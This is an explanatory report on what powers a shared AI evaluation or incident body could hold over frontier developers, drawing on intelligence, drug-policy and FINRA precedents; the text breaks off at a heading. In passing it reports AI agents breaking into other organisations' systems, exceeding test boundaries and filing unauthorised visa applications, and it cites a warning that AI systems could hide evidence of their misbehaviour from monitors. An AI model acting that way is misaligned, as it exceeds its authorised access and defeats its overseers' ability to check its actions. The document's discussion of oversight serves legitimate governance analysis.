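# What authority a shared AI evaluation or incident body can hold over developers that control their own budgets and models

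## What a shared AI evaluation body is, and what developers control

A shared AI evaluation body is an organisation that tests, audits or investigates the AI models of several developers, the companies that train frontier models. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and outsiders identify them by the computing power used to train them or by their test results. Each developer decides its own spending, training runs and releases. Governments, nonprofits and the developers themselves have set up organisations to test these models or to agree on safety practice, and in September 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reported to be planning another. None of the organisations introduced below can order a developer to do anything. Whether they still have authority depends on what other powers they hold and which of a developer's decisions those powers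 can affect.

### Coordinating bodies, owners, regulators and auditors

A coordinating body is an organisation that aligns the conduct of several independent units without owning or managing them. It lacks an owner's budget control, which is the power to grant, withhold or move the money and computing capacity that a unit uses. A parent company that objects to a training run at its AI laboratory can refuse to pay for the chips, but a coordinating body has to persuade someone with that power to act.

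A regulator with licensing power doesn't control a developer's budget either, but it has nearly as much authority as if it did, because the developer needs its permission. Britain has no such regulator for frontier AI. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the country's safeguards, including the lack of a "power to stop" and of statutory powers to access the models.

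A hired auditor, at the other extreme, works for one client on terms the client has agreed to. Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is of this type, even though Accenture's staff will be embedded evaluators, meaning outside assessors who work inside the company with continuing access to its systems and staff. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both promoted independent evaluation firms, but according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, the companies can limit those firms' access and dispense with their evaluations. No single developer can dismiss a shared body. A developer can still leave, and if only three or four companies belong, one departure may do as much damage as a dismissal.

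A self-regulatory organisation falls between the auditor and the licensing regulator: it is a private industry body that writes and enforces rules for its members. In the United States, it usually works under the supervision of a government agency, which approves, changes or replaces its rules. The most common example in this debate is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms with industry funding, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. A self-regulatory organisation is a coordinating body because it doesn't own or run its members, but it can punish them.

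A body can move gradually from one of these categories to another. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes a proposal that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published in July 2026. Developers would submit models to a standards body up to thirty days before release, voluntarily at first. Once the process was shown to work, developers would have to take part to deploy a model in the United States. The body would then in effect be a licensing regulator, and its lack of control over budgets would matter much less.

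### Why several developers would share one

Developers already test their own models and invite others to test them, but the main limit of this testing is that it doesn't produce comparable results across developers. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, evaluators say that no standards govern how they work with companies or what goes into their reports, and the "system cards" that companies publish with new models often give little detail on how the results were obtained. British MPs heard that companies also apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. A minister who wants to know which of two models poses the greater hacking risk may therefore get scores from two different tests. A shared body could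 put both models through one test protocol, with the same tasks, tools, computing budget, safeguards and scoring rules.

A shared body can also warn developers about each other's incidents and near misses. An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside its authorised limits, and a near miss is one that could have caused harm but did not. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* recounts that OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Most near misses don't become public. A developer that learned promptly how a rival's agents had got around their restrictions could check its own systems for the same weakness.

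Evaluators are also scarce. The head of Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI companies' work, told NPR that the evaluation field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. If each developer assembles its own panel of testers, the panels will draw on the same few specialists and build similar tests. The article from the Council on Foreign Relations proposes that industry money pay for testing infrastructure that every evaluator can use, and that money from outside the industry pay for deciding what "safe" means.

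Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports Meta's position that each firm should answer for the safety of its own products. A single body would also have drawbacks. The Council on Foreign Relations article points out that there is no settled science of frontier assessment, so a common test could be wrong for everybody at once, whereas several rival tests would at least disagree. A body with early access to every laboratory's models would also be one of the world's most attractive targets for spies. Both problems apply mainly to common testing. Sharing warnings requires neither an agreed measure of danger nor a central store of models, so it looks like the easiest of the three benefits to get, although incident reports can be sensitive too.

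### Five existing bodies and a planned one

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models for national security risks such as hacking and biological weapons. By October 2026 the government had renamed it CAISSI. Its current mission statement, on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, provides for voluntary agreements with developers and help with voluntary standards, but gives it no power to make a developer hand over a model.

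The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the British government's science and technology department and describes itself as a research organisation. When the institute was new, techUK (2024), the UK technology trade association, stressed that it was not a regulator and that developers would still decide on releases. In November 2026, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, found that the institute still had no legal power to compel companies to share models and relied on their goodwill. That may change, as Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reports that ministers tabled a clause in October which would let the government inspect AI companies and test their products, wherever the companies are based.

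Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) is a private American nonprofit that measures what frontier models can do on their own. It also investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and code. METR says it takes no funding from frontier laboratories (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*). It has no legal power over them and works with unreleased models only where a developer lets it.

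The AI Evaluator Forum is an industry group for AI evaluators. Its chair, Conrad Stosz, works at the AI research nonprofit Transluce. The forum has no legal power over developers, and evaluation organisations voluntarily adopt AEF-1, its standard for outside evaluations.

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the developers' own association, the Frontier Model Forum, to work on frontier safety and industry standards. It is a private body with no legal power over anyone. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of the plans for a successor, quotes someone who had been involved in the forum's work and doubted that such organisations solve much. This person thought companies and policymakers sometimes set up new bodies to answer public worry.

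The new body is provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the planners aimed to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. They modelled it on FINRA, but without a government supervisor. They had wanted federal oversight, but gave up on it for the time being when a draft executive order failed to win enough support in the Trump administration. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) adds that nobody has set out what enforcement powers SAFA would have. 李 reports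 that the planners also haven't settled how SAFA would divide testing with CAISI, so it could add to the duplicated work that a shared body should reduce.

### What a developer decides alone

No outside body has to agree before a frontier developer in the United States or Britain makes any of these decisions:

- how much money to spend in total
- how much computing capacity to buy or rent, and how to divide it between projects
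- how many people work on safety
- when to start, stop or resume a training run
- whether its own staff and automated agents may use a new model inside the company
- when to release a model to the public, and with what safeguards
- whether to withdraw a model after release

The US government has been content to leave this control with developers. When AI executives began saying in September 2026 that development was moving too fast, a White House official told Curi that the companies had "every right, reason and ability to throttle their models".

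Outside evaluators can do little about a developer's total spending, computing capacity or staffing. They need a model to examine, and by the time one exists the developer has spent the money. An auditor could check, for example, whether a company kept a promise to put a certain share of its computing into safety research, and an embarrassing result might influence next year's budget. That influence would be slow and indirect, and would depend on the company having made a promise specific enough to check.

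Training runs are a more promising point to intervene, because a run lasts long enough for someone to look at intermediate results and stop it. But outsiders seldom see those results. Developers grant access one release at a time and at their own discretion, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article. In October 2026, CAISI, the US National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary practices for training and testing highly capable AI agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, one of these is that a company should start or resume a training run only if its senior leadership is satisfied with the level of risk. The agencies also advise companies to have outside auditors assess their controls, but the company's own leaders still decide whether to continue.

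Internal use of AI models has mattered more than the design of most evaluation schemes suggests. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security test. A body that checks models only before public release would have acted too late, however good its tests were. British MPs drew the same lesson and want safeguards to apply during development.

Outside evaluation currently has the best chance of changing a developer's decision before a public release. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told NPR that the process is a cycle in which evaluators test the model, the developer fixes the problems they find, and the evaluators test again before the developer decides whether to release it. A bad result can lead the developer to add safeguards, disclose the problem or postpone the launch. But outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before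 a public release, according to Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies what AI systems can do. A serious finding in the second week leaves almost no time for a fix and another round of tests unless the developer postpones the release.

After release, an evaluation can still lead a developer to withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. The developer may be unable to withdraw an open-weight model, because anyone can download and copy it, so an outside opinion has to come before publication to be useful.

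### Eight powers, from asking to blocking

The powers an outside body might hold can be ranked from weak to strong by how much of a decision they take away from the developer. The ranking is rough, because a damaging publication could easily cost a company more than a small fine.

1. Ask. The body requests information or action, and the developer may refuse. In the October practices, for example, the US agencies ask companies to share details of control failures and near misses with them voluntarily.

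2. See. The body examines documents, models or logs, or talks to staff. If it has an enforceable claim to do so, that claim is an information right; otherwise it has access as a favour. Accenture's evaluators will have employee-like access at Anthropic because Anthropic chose to give it.

3. Test. The body runs its own experiments on a model. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models still unreleased, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* notes that developers frequently supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the model is capable of underneath.

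4. Set standards. The body lays down how others should test, report or behave. AEF-1, the evaluators' standard, includes the guideline that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

5. Publish. The body tells the public what it found. In December 2025 UK AISI released its Frontier AI Trends Report, which draws on two years of testing leading models, as the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) explains.

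6. Recommend. The body names a step that a developer ought to take. This goes further than publishing a finding, since outsiders can later check whether the developer took the step. In October 2026 UK AISI published its view of technical best practice for companies developing frontier AI, which those companies are free to ignore.

7. Penalise. The developer pays for refusing or for breaking a rule. Australia announced in November 2026 that it would legislate for this. Under the plan, which Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) describes, a new regulator would enforce duties to report incidents and allow independent evaluation, with "significant penalties" for companies that don't comply. There is no draft law yet.

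8. Block. The body stops a training run or a release. The regulator that British MPs have proposed could pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend services whose risks nobody can control.

If developers agree, a body that doesn't control their budgets can hold any power from making requests to making recommendations. To impose penalties, it needs either a membership contract that developers would be worse off leaving, or an outside party, such as a government or a large customer, that acts on its reports. A body that can block developers from proceeding is a licensing regulator.

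The powers also depend on one another, so a restriction on a weaker one also limits the stronger ones. Developers today usually grant access under a non-disclosure agreement, so an evaluator may test a model thoroughly, find something alarming, and then need the developer's consent to publish it.

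## Coordinating agencies that keep their own budgets

Two US government offices have to align agencies that control their own budgets. The Director of National Intelligence coordinates the intelligence agencies, most of which belong to larger departments such as Defense. The Office of National Drug Control Policy coordinates federal work against illegal drugs. Congress gave both offices some say over agency budgets, which is more than any shared AI evaluation body has over a developer. Both have still struggled to influence the largest departments, and the drug office secured more money from the Defense Department only with the White House present to settle the dispute.

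### The Director of National Intelligence

Congress created the post in 2004, as recommended by the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001. Until then, the head of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had also coordinated the other intelligence agencies. Many observers thought the Secretary of Defense was more powerful, because he controlled an estimated 85% of the intelligence budget.

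The Director now oversees 18 agencies and offices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Director of National Intelligence (DNI)* (2024). Their main source of money is the National Intelligence Program, for which Congress appropriated $76.5 billion in fiscal 2024. A separate military programme, whose budget the Director only helps draft, received $29.8 billion.

The US Code's *Responsibilities and authorities of the Director of National Intelligence* (2018) sets out the Director's powers over this money. Each year the Director tells departments and agencies what to prioritise. They send back proposals and any other information the Director requests for the budget. The Director then determines a single budget for the programme and presents it to the President for approval. Department heads who disagree can attach comments.

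After Congress appropriates the money, the Director decides how to divide it but never holds it. The Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, releases it on the Director's instructions, and it reaches the agencies through the heads of their departments. Each department's accounts are managed by a comptroller, who could block the Director's decisions by withholding the money. The Director's remedy is to report the comptroller to the President and Congress, which the Director must do within 15 days of learning that a comptroller has broken the law or ignored an instruction.

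Once Congress has voted money, agencies generally can't shift it between programmes without the Director's approval. The Director can also shift funds, but only with the budget office's consent and after consulting the affected department heads. The money has to go to a higher-priority intelligence activity, and the move can't end an acquisition programme. In the 2018 edition of the code, the total taken from any one department or agency in a year also has to stay below $150 million and below 5% of its money under the programme.

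Both ceilings apply, and the dollar ceiling is the lower one for any agency with a budget of more than $3 billion. An agency with $10 billion could lose at most 1.5% of it. A department head can waive the ceilings by agreeing to the transfer, so the Director can take a larger sum only with the department's consent.

Since 2010 the Director has also been able to review a failure at an agency and recommend corrective action, including dismissals. The head of the agency decides whether to follow a recommendation, but must explain any rejection to the congressional intelligence committees.

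The Congressional Research Service's *Director of National Intelligence Statutory Authorities* (2011) gives several reasons why people doubted that the Director had enough power. Michael McConnell, the second Director, reportedly told a conference of federal officials in April 2007 that he lacked the authority to lead the agencies, because he had no direct management authority over any of them except the CIA. Members of Congress had disagreed in 2004 about how much control the Director should have over the budgets of the big Defense agencies. Congress settled the matter with a clause under which the President would issue guidelines to protect the departments' own responsibilities. When Dennis Blair, McConnell's successor, abruptly resigned in May 2010, some observers concluded that he hadn't been able to use his powers.

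The Senate Intelligence Committee backed several new powers for the Director, but the House committee supported fewer and was disappointed that he had "not assumed a more directive role" with the powers he already had. It also complained that his office had been inconsistent about whether it was a coordinator or an executor. McConnell partly agreed, conceding that intelligence leaders had never fully defined the new powers in their guidance to the agencies.

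The committee's view is supported by the fact that by 2011 no President had issued the guidelines meant to protect the departments. Some observers thought this was because no Director had pushed hard enough for Defense to ask for them. But a Director who needs the Secretary of Defense's cooperation every week has good reasons to avoid a fight over a comptroller. If using a power would put that cooperation at risk, the power isn't very useful. It is hard to tell from outside whether the Directors lacked power, nerve, or both.

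### Budget certification at the drug office

The Office of National Drug Control Policy has weaker formal powers. Congress created it in 1988 within the President's staff, and people often call its head the drug czar. The office can't set any agency's budget, but it certifies budgets by stating in writing whether an agency's proposed drug control spending is adequate for the national drug strategy.

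The most detailed account of certification is GAO's *ONDCP Efforts to Manage the National Drug Control Budget* (1999). GAO, now the Government Accountability Office, audits federal programmes for Congress. The procedure runs through most of the year before Congress votes:

1. The drug office publishes its strategy, and by 1 July it sends each department its recommendations for funding.
2. In the summer, agencies send the office their drug budgets at the same time as they send them to their own superiors.
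3. The office replies with a letter naming the programmes that need more money. In 1997 the drug czar took these letters to meetings with Cabinet members.
4. In the autumn, departments send their requests to the drug office and the White House budget office. The drug office then certifies each request or refuses to.
5. The budget office decides how much each department may ask for. The drug office can appeal, the President settles what remains in dispute, and Congress votes on the result.

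The test of adequacy is a judgment, not a technical measure. Internal memos describe it as the collective opinion of the office's analysts and managers that an agency is asking for enough.

For fiscal 1999 the office made decisions on 14 departments, agencies and programmes that accounted for about 93% of the proposed drug budget. It certified ten on full submissions and three on incomplete ones, and refused to certify Defense. It called the State Department's request only "minimally" adequate.

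The Department of Defense had budgeted a preliminary $809 million for drug programs. The drug office wanted $950 million, with the extra $141 million for coca reduction in the Andes, operations in Mexico and the Caribbean, and the National Guard. The Secretary of Defense replied that the increases were excessive and that Congress hadn't yet authorised some of the work. The 1988 law obliged departments to comply with the office's recommendations before submitting their budgets, but the dispute continued. The drug czar wrote to senior officials in the administration and Congress, and appealed to the budget office. In December, Defense and the budget office agreed on $883 million, including about $75 million for three of the four initiatives.

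The drug office therefore got a little over half of what it had asked for. It is unclear how much of that was due to its refusal, because Defense had warned in September that its figures weren't final and might rise. Congress later added emergency money that brought the total to $937 million, close to the office's original figure, but GAO found it difficult to isolate the office's influence on that decision.

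The drug office got a faster response from the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration, an agency of the health department. In October 1997 the drug office drafted a letter refusing to certify the agency's budget request and asking for at least $450 million more, mostly for drug treatment. After two meetings the health department raised the request by about $192 million, which the agency's officials described as an unusual accommodation, and the drug office certified it about a week later. But the White House budget office then cut other parts of the agency's budget, which left the President's proposal lower than the request the drug office had originally found inadequate.

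GAO tracked four agencies through the whole process. In millions of dollars, their drug budgets changed as follows:

| Agency | Fiscal 1998 budget | Autumn request | President's proposal | Fiscal 1999 budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug Enforcement Administration | 1,200 | 1,309 | 1,255 | 1,299 |
| Customs Service | 606 | 773 | 673 | 956 |
| Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration | 1,320 | 1,438, then 1,630 | 1,360 | 1,481 |
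| Defense | 848 | 809 | 883 | 937 |

For every agency except Defense, the President proposed less than the office had certified. Certification led some agencies to change their budget requests, but the White House and Congress decided their funding.

The drug office had stronger powers than certification but hardly used them. Agencies needed its approval to move more than $5 million of drug money, and its officials couldn't recall ever refusing. It could transfer up to 3% of an agency's drug budget to another agency if both agreed, but it had never done so. It could also issue a "funds control notice" to direct how an agency spent its drug money or stop it spending on a particular project. By 1999 it had never issued one. Officials told GAO they preferred to negotiate, and that a forced transfer could damage their relations with the agencies. GAO thought the power to issue notices made the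 office's requests more persuasive, which is plausible but hard to check.

### The quarrel over drug data

The drug office's early dispute with the health department bears more directly on AI evaluation, because it was about who decides how to measure the problem. The law made the health department responsible for collecting data on drug use. According to GAO's *Reauthorization of the Office of National Drug Control Policy* (1993), the drug office nevertheless claimed a right to approve the department's surveys and threatened to withhold approval unless the department met its requests. It once insisted on doubling the size of a survey to get more reliable figures for minorities, young people and urban groups. Health officials told GAO that the change cost several million dollars and improved the data only modestly.

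The drug office, for its part, complained that the department had been slow to supply data it needed for policy. GAO accepted that the office should be consulted, but found that the 1988 law gave it no authority to approve the surveys. The office also had a conflict of interest, because people judged it largely by whether drug use was falling, and the health department's data were the evidence. GAO found that the office had once reported a decline in frequent cocaine use based on a misleading treatment of those data. A shared AI body that designed the tests and also had to show that frontier models were becoming safer would face the same temptation to overstate progress.

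The drug office had poor relations with several departments. In 24 of 28 interviews at the education, justice and health departments, officials complained to GAO about disagreements with the office, and some called its oversight micromanagement. Defense officials had no such complaints in 1993. The drug office and the health department later set up a joint working group on data, and officials on both sides said it helped.

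### What agencies thought by 2011

GAO returned to the subject in *Office of National Drug Control Policy* (2011), by which time the drug budget had reached about $22 billion and covered 49 departments, agencies and programmes. It sent a questionnaire to six of them. Five rated the process somewhat or very effective at identifying priorities, and five said the same about securing enough resources for the strategy. GAO warned that the answers didn't necessarily apply to other agencies.

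Five of the six agencies said the drug office's guidance was only one factor in setting their priorities, in most cases because the White House budget office or their own department made the decisions. Four said the timing of the guidance was a problem. In three of the previous five years, two agencies had to submit their first budget drafts to their departments before the guidance arrived, so they couldn't follow it. A shared AI body could easily make the same mistake by giving advice about safety work after a developer has allocated its computing capacity for the year.

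The office had still refused to certify only one budget, Defense's for fiscal 1999. Its officials told GAO that being able to refuse gave them valuable leverage in negotiations. They had an interest in saying so, but the health department's retreat in 1997 suggests they were right at least sometimes.

The office's standing has also depended on the President. Sacco and Finklea (2021), in *Office of National Drug Control Policy and Its Role*, report that the drug czar sat in the Cabinet from 1993 to 2009 but not afterwards. The office issued no strategy in 2017 or 2018, which left little basis for judging whether an agency's budget was adequate.

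### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group to coordinate AI policy, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. The announcement came five days after leading AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the group's other members include Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

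Trump described the Force's task in a social media post quoted in Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. The Force is to coordinate "the effort of the Federal Government" to keep America's lead in AI and protect Americans' interests. It is also to coordinate the government's dealings with consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the government's role (Financial Express, *Who is Jay Clayton?*, 2026). The report is due around 1 February 2027, counting from the announcement.

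This task gives the Force no money to distribute and no power to give orders to a developer. Clayton's budget powers as Director cover only intelligence spending, so they don't extend to the Commerce Department, where CAISI sits, or to private companies. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026), relaying Reuters, reports that the Force will examine how people currently report AI hacks and other incidents, and how the government could respond better with its existing authority.

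The Force does have political weight. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), Clayton recounted that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests. He said the government then told the company to help those affected and prevent a recurrence. A developer has reason to listen to an official who reports directly to the President. But Clayton also said the Force was considering mandatory incident reporting, which suggests he doesn't want to depend on political weight alone.

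The main development since then is that the Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes it as the department's principal point of contact with Clayton's group. When asked, the department's prosecutors should notify the task force before they open an AI investigation or bring charges. The task force coordinates prosecutors who all answer to the Attorney General, while Clayton's group has to work across departments and will need a department or Congress to act on many of its proposals. By the time Clayton's group reports, Congress will have new Democratic majorities, which Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts will investigate the AI companies.

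### Agencies share a superior and developers don't

The American record is only a partial guide to what a shared AI body could do, because both the Director of National Intelligence and the Office of National Drug Control Policy rely on someone above the agencies to settle disputes. The Director reports disobedient comptrollers to the President and Congress. The drug office appealed to the White House over the Defense Department's budget and got a settlement within about seven weeks.

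If SAFA, the body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, reviewed each member's safety spending and found OpenAI's inadequate, it could send OpenAI the same kind of letter that the drug office sent to Defense. But OpenAI's board is responsible only for OpenAI, and no executive has authority over all three companies. SAFA could publish its letter or take it to the government, but it would ordinarily have nobody to appeal to.

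American developers do share a superior in Congress, which can pass laws that bind all of them, but legislation would be a slow way to settle a dispute about one company's computing capacity. Congress votes on agencies' budgets every year, whether or not they have quarrelled with a coordinator, but it has no regular occasion to review a developer's spending. It also has less power over foreign developers.

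The source of the money also differs. The drug office mostly urged agencies to request more from Congress, which many agencies are happy to do. A developer that agreed to spend more on safety would have to find the money itself or take computing capacity away from products that earn revenue. Responses to the 2011 questionnaire suggest how agencies react when they have to make such tradeoffs. Three of the six complained that the drug office set priorities without recommending what to cut to pay for them.

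Rivalry between companies makes this worse. A developer that pauses a training run may fall behind its competitors, whereas an agency that delays a programme doesn't usually lose customers to another agency. A developer can leave a voluntary body that asks it to pause, but an agency can't leave the government. The law also required agencies to send the drug office their requests while these were still under discussion. A shared AI body would need a right to similar information before it could begin a similar review.

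Companies could be easier to coordinate in two respects, though. First, there are far fewer of them. The drug office gave up on reviewing every programme's budget because there were hundreds of submissions and too few staff to read them, whereas a body for frontier developers might have only three or four plans to examine. Second, companies could agree by contract to have an arbitrator settle any future disputes with the shared body, and a court could then enforce the agreement. Departments can't bargain away their legal duties so freely. The difficulty is getting companies to sign, and to stay in the agreement after the arbitrator has ruled against them.

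### What would count as a budget power over a developer

The most direct equivalent of the Director's power to determine a budget would be a required safety share, a minimum percentage of computing capacity that each developer had to use for safety research. A shared body would set the percentage and check developers' records for compliance. The rule's effect would depend heavily on what counted as safety research. The drug office had a similar problem when it widened the drug budget in 2011, and had to leave some programmes out temporarily because they had no acceptable way of estimating how much of their money went on drug control. Safety research would be at least as hard to separate from other work in AI, because research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it a better product.

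A hold on a training run would resemble the drug office's funds control notice, which could stop an agency from spending on a particular project. The developer would need the body's consent to start a run above a certain size, or to resume one after an incident. A hold would be easier to verify than a safety share, because the body would only need to check whether the run had stopped. It would also be much more expensive for the developer, because idle chips still cost money.

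No coordinating body in the United States or Britain has either power over a frontier developer. British MPs have proposed a regulator that could hold a training run, but it doesn't exist yet.

A more modest power might be easier to obtain. Agencies need the Director's approval to move intelligence money that Congress has already assigned to a programme. Similarly, a developer could choose and announce what share of its capacity goes to safety research, and agree not to move that capacity to other work without the shared body's consent. The body would only have to judge whether the developer had a good reason for going back on its own figure, not how much safety research is enough. A developer could still evade this by promising very little, but others could compare its figure with its rivals'.

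## Rights to information and access

To check a developer's promise about computing capacity, a shared body would need to see the developer's records. It would need other kinds of access to test a model or find out why an agent broke its restrictions. Today most outside evaluators see only what the developer agrees to show them. By contrast, FINRA can punish brokerage firms in the United States for withholding information, and the European Commission can do the same to AI companies that sell in the European Union.

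### What each kind of access reveals

An evaluator with only the public interface uses a model on the same terms as any customer. That is enough to compare released models on ordinary tasks and to look for dangerous answers that get past the safeguards. But if a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, the evaluator can't tell whether the model lacks the skill or a filter blocked the answer. The evaluator also can't use the public interface to judge a model before its release.

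Evaluators can measure a model's underlying skill by testing it with the safeguards lowered, which matters because someone may later get around the safeguards or steal the model. In a post on cyber evaluations, OpenAI (2026) cautioned that such tests don't measure how models ordinarily behave in public use. To judge the safeguards, an evaluator also has to test the model with them on. Testing without them can be dangerous. OpenAI disclosed in the same post that its models had gone beyond the intended boundaries of tests at two outside organisations.

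A model's raw reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text it generates while working through a task. An evaluator who reads it may be able to tell an honest mistake from an attempt to cheat. Logs of what agents have done inside the company can show whether the same behaviour occurs outside tests. Either record may be incomplete. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems could cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour, and recommended that developers protect their monitoring tools as carefully as any security-critical system.

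An evaluator with access to a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its behavior, can run deeper experiments. It can train the model a little further to bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss, or examine the model's internal calculations. Saved copies from different stages of training, called checkpoints, can help show when an unwanted behavior began. The evaluator can do all of this on the developer's machines, without taking a copy of the model. But researchers can't yet reliably use a model's internal calculations to predict what it will do.

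Evaluators also need access to models that developers use only internally, since these can do harm before anyone outside the company knows they exist. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. This pilot had a four-week assessment window, but it is probably the closest any outside group has come to doing a shared body's work on unreleased models.

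Safety documents let an evaluator check a developer's reasoning. METR read a private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Such documents are limited because the developer writes them and because they can't describe problems that nobody at the company has looked for.

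Interviews with staff can fill some of these gaps. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. But employees can be badly wrong. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that staff in informal polls at Anthropic estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence and, after examining the company's internal data, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

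### Access by contract

Most evaluators of unreleased models rely on an agreement with the developer. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of one such agreement. From early December 2026, Transluce's staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI reviewing the company's alignment evaluations, which test for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. They will have access to a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and to the models' raw reasoning. They will also see safety documents and many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs.

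If Transluce wants to see anything else, it has to ask OpenAI, which decides whether to allow it. Transluce can raise a refusal with its point of contact at the company, then with OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Although Transluce describes the committee as independent, it is part of OpenAI's governance, so no outsider hears the dispute. After that, Transluce's remedy is to report publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI declined, and how the refusal affected Transluce's conclusions.

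A contract could give an evaluator an enforceable right to information. If a developer promised to hand over specified logs within ten days, the evaluator could enforce the promise in court or before an arbitrator. But a developer is unlikely to promise material it can't foresee, which is often what an evaluator most needs. Contracts also expire, so a developer that dislikes an evaluator's conclusions can decline to renew without refusing a request.

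The US government also relies on consent. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 provides for voluntary access to models up to 30 days before release, so a developer that gives less access, or none, breaks no rule. Developers were already cooperating voluntarily before the order. CAISI had tested unreleased models, and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's voluntary agreements with the American and British institutes.

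The order's main contribution may be its timetable. It allows up to 30 days, or about 21 working days, which is just enough to meet AEF-1's guideline of 20. Private evaluators often get less than half as long. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer could choose to offer just a week.

### Access as a condition of membership

Under Rule 8210, FINRA's staff can require a member firm, or a person associated with one, to provide information, testify, and open books and records for inspection and copying. The demand must relate to an investigation, complaint, examination or proceeding, but FINRA doesn't need a court's permission to make it.

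FINRA can deal with a refusal through an expedited procedure:

1. Staff send the firm or person a request for information with a deadline.
2. If the information doesn't arrive, staff can send a notice of suspension, which takes effect after 21 days unless the recipient complies or asks for a hearing.
3. If a suspended firm or person doesn't ask FINRA to end the suspension within three months of the notice, FINRA automatically expels the firm or bars the person from the industry.
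4. The firm or person can seek review by the Securities and Exchange Commission, and after that by a federal court.

FINRA's power to expel firms has become less certain. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped it from expelling Alpine Securities, a brokerage firm, before the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the decision. The court thought a private body probably couldn't put a firm out of business without prior government review. The dispute wasn't about refusing information, but the ruling may slow expulsions for that too.

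Federal law generally requires brokerage firms that deal with the public to belong to FINRA, so a firm expelled for refusing a request for information under Rule 8210 loses its business, and an individual barred for refusing loses a career. FINRA has no power to subpoena outsiders, so it can't use the rule to get records directly from a firm's bank or customers.

SAFA could copy the wording of Rule 8210 into its membership contract, but the rule would be much weaker there because a developer that SAFA expelled could carry on training and selling models. Expulsion would mainly cause embarrassment unless governments, insurers or large customers insisted on membership. SAFA would also have trouble checking a developer's answers against its cloud provider's records of computing use, because the provider wouldn't be a member. The contract could solve this by requiring members to authorise their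 cloud providers to answer SAFA's questions.

### Access by law

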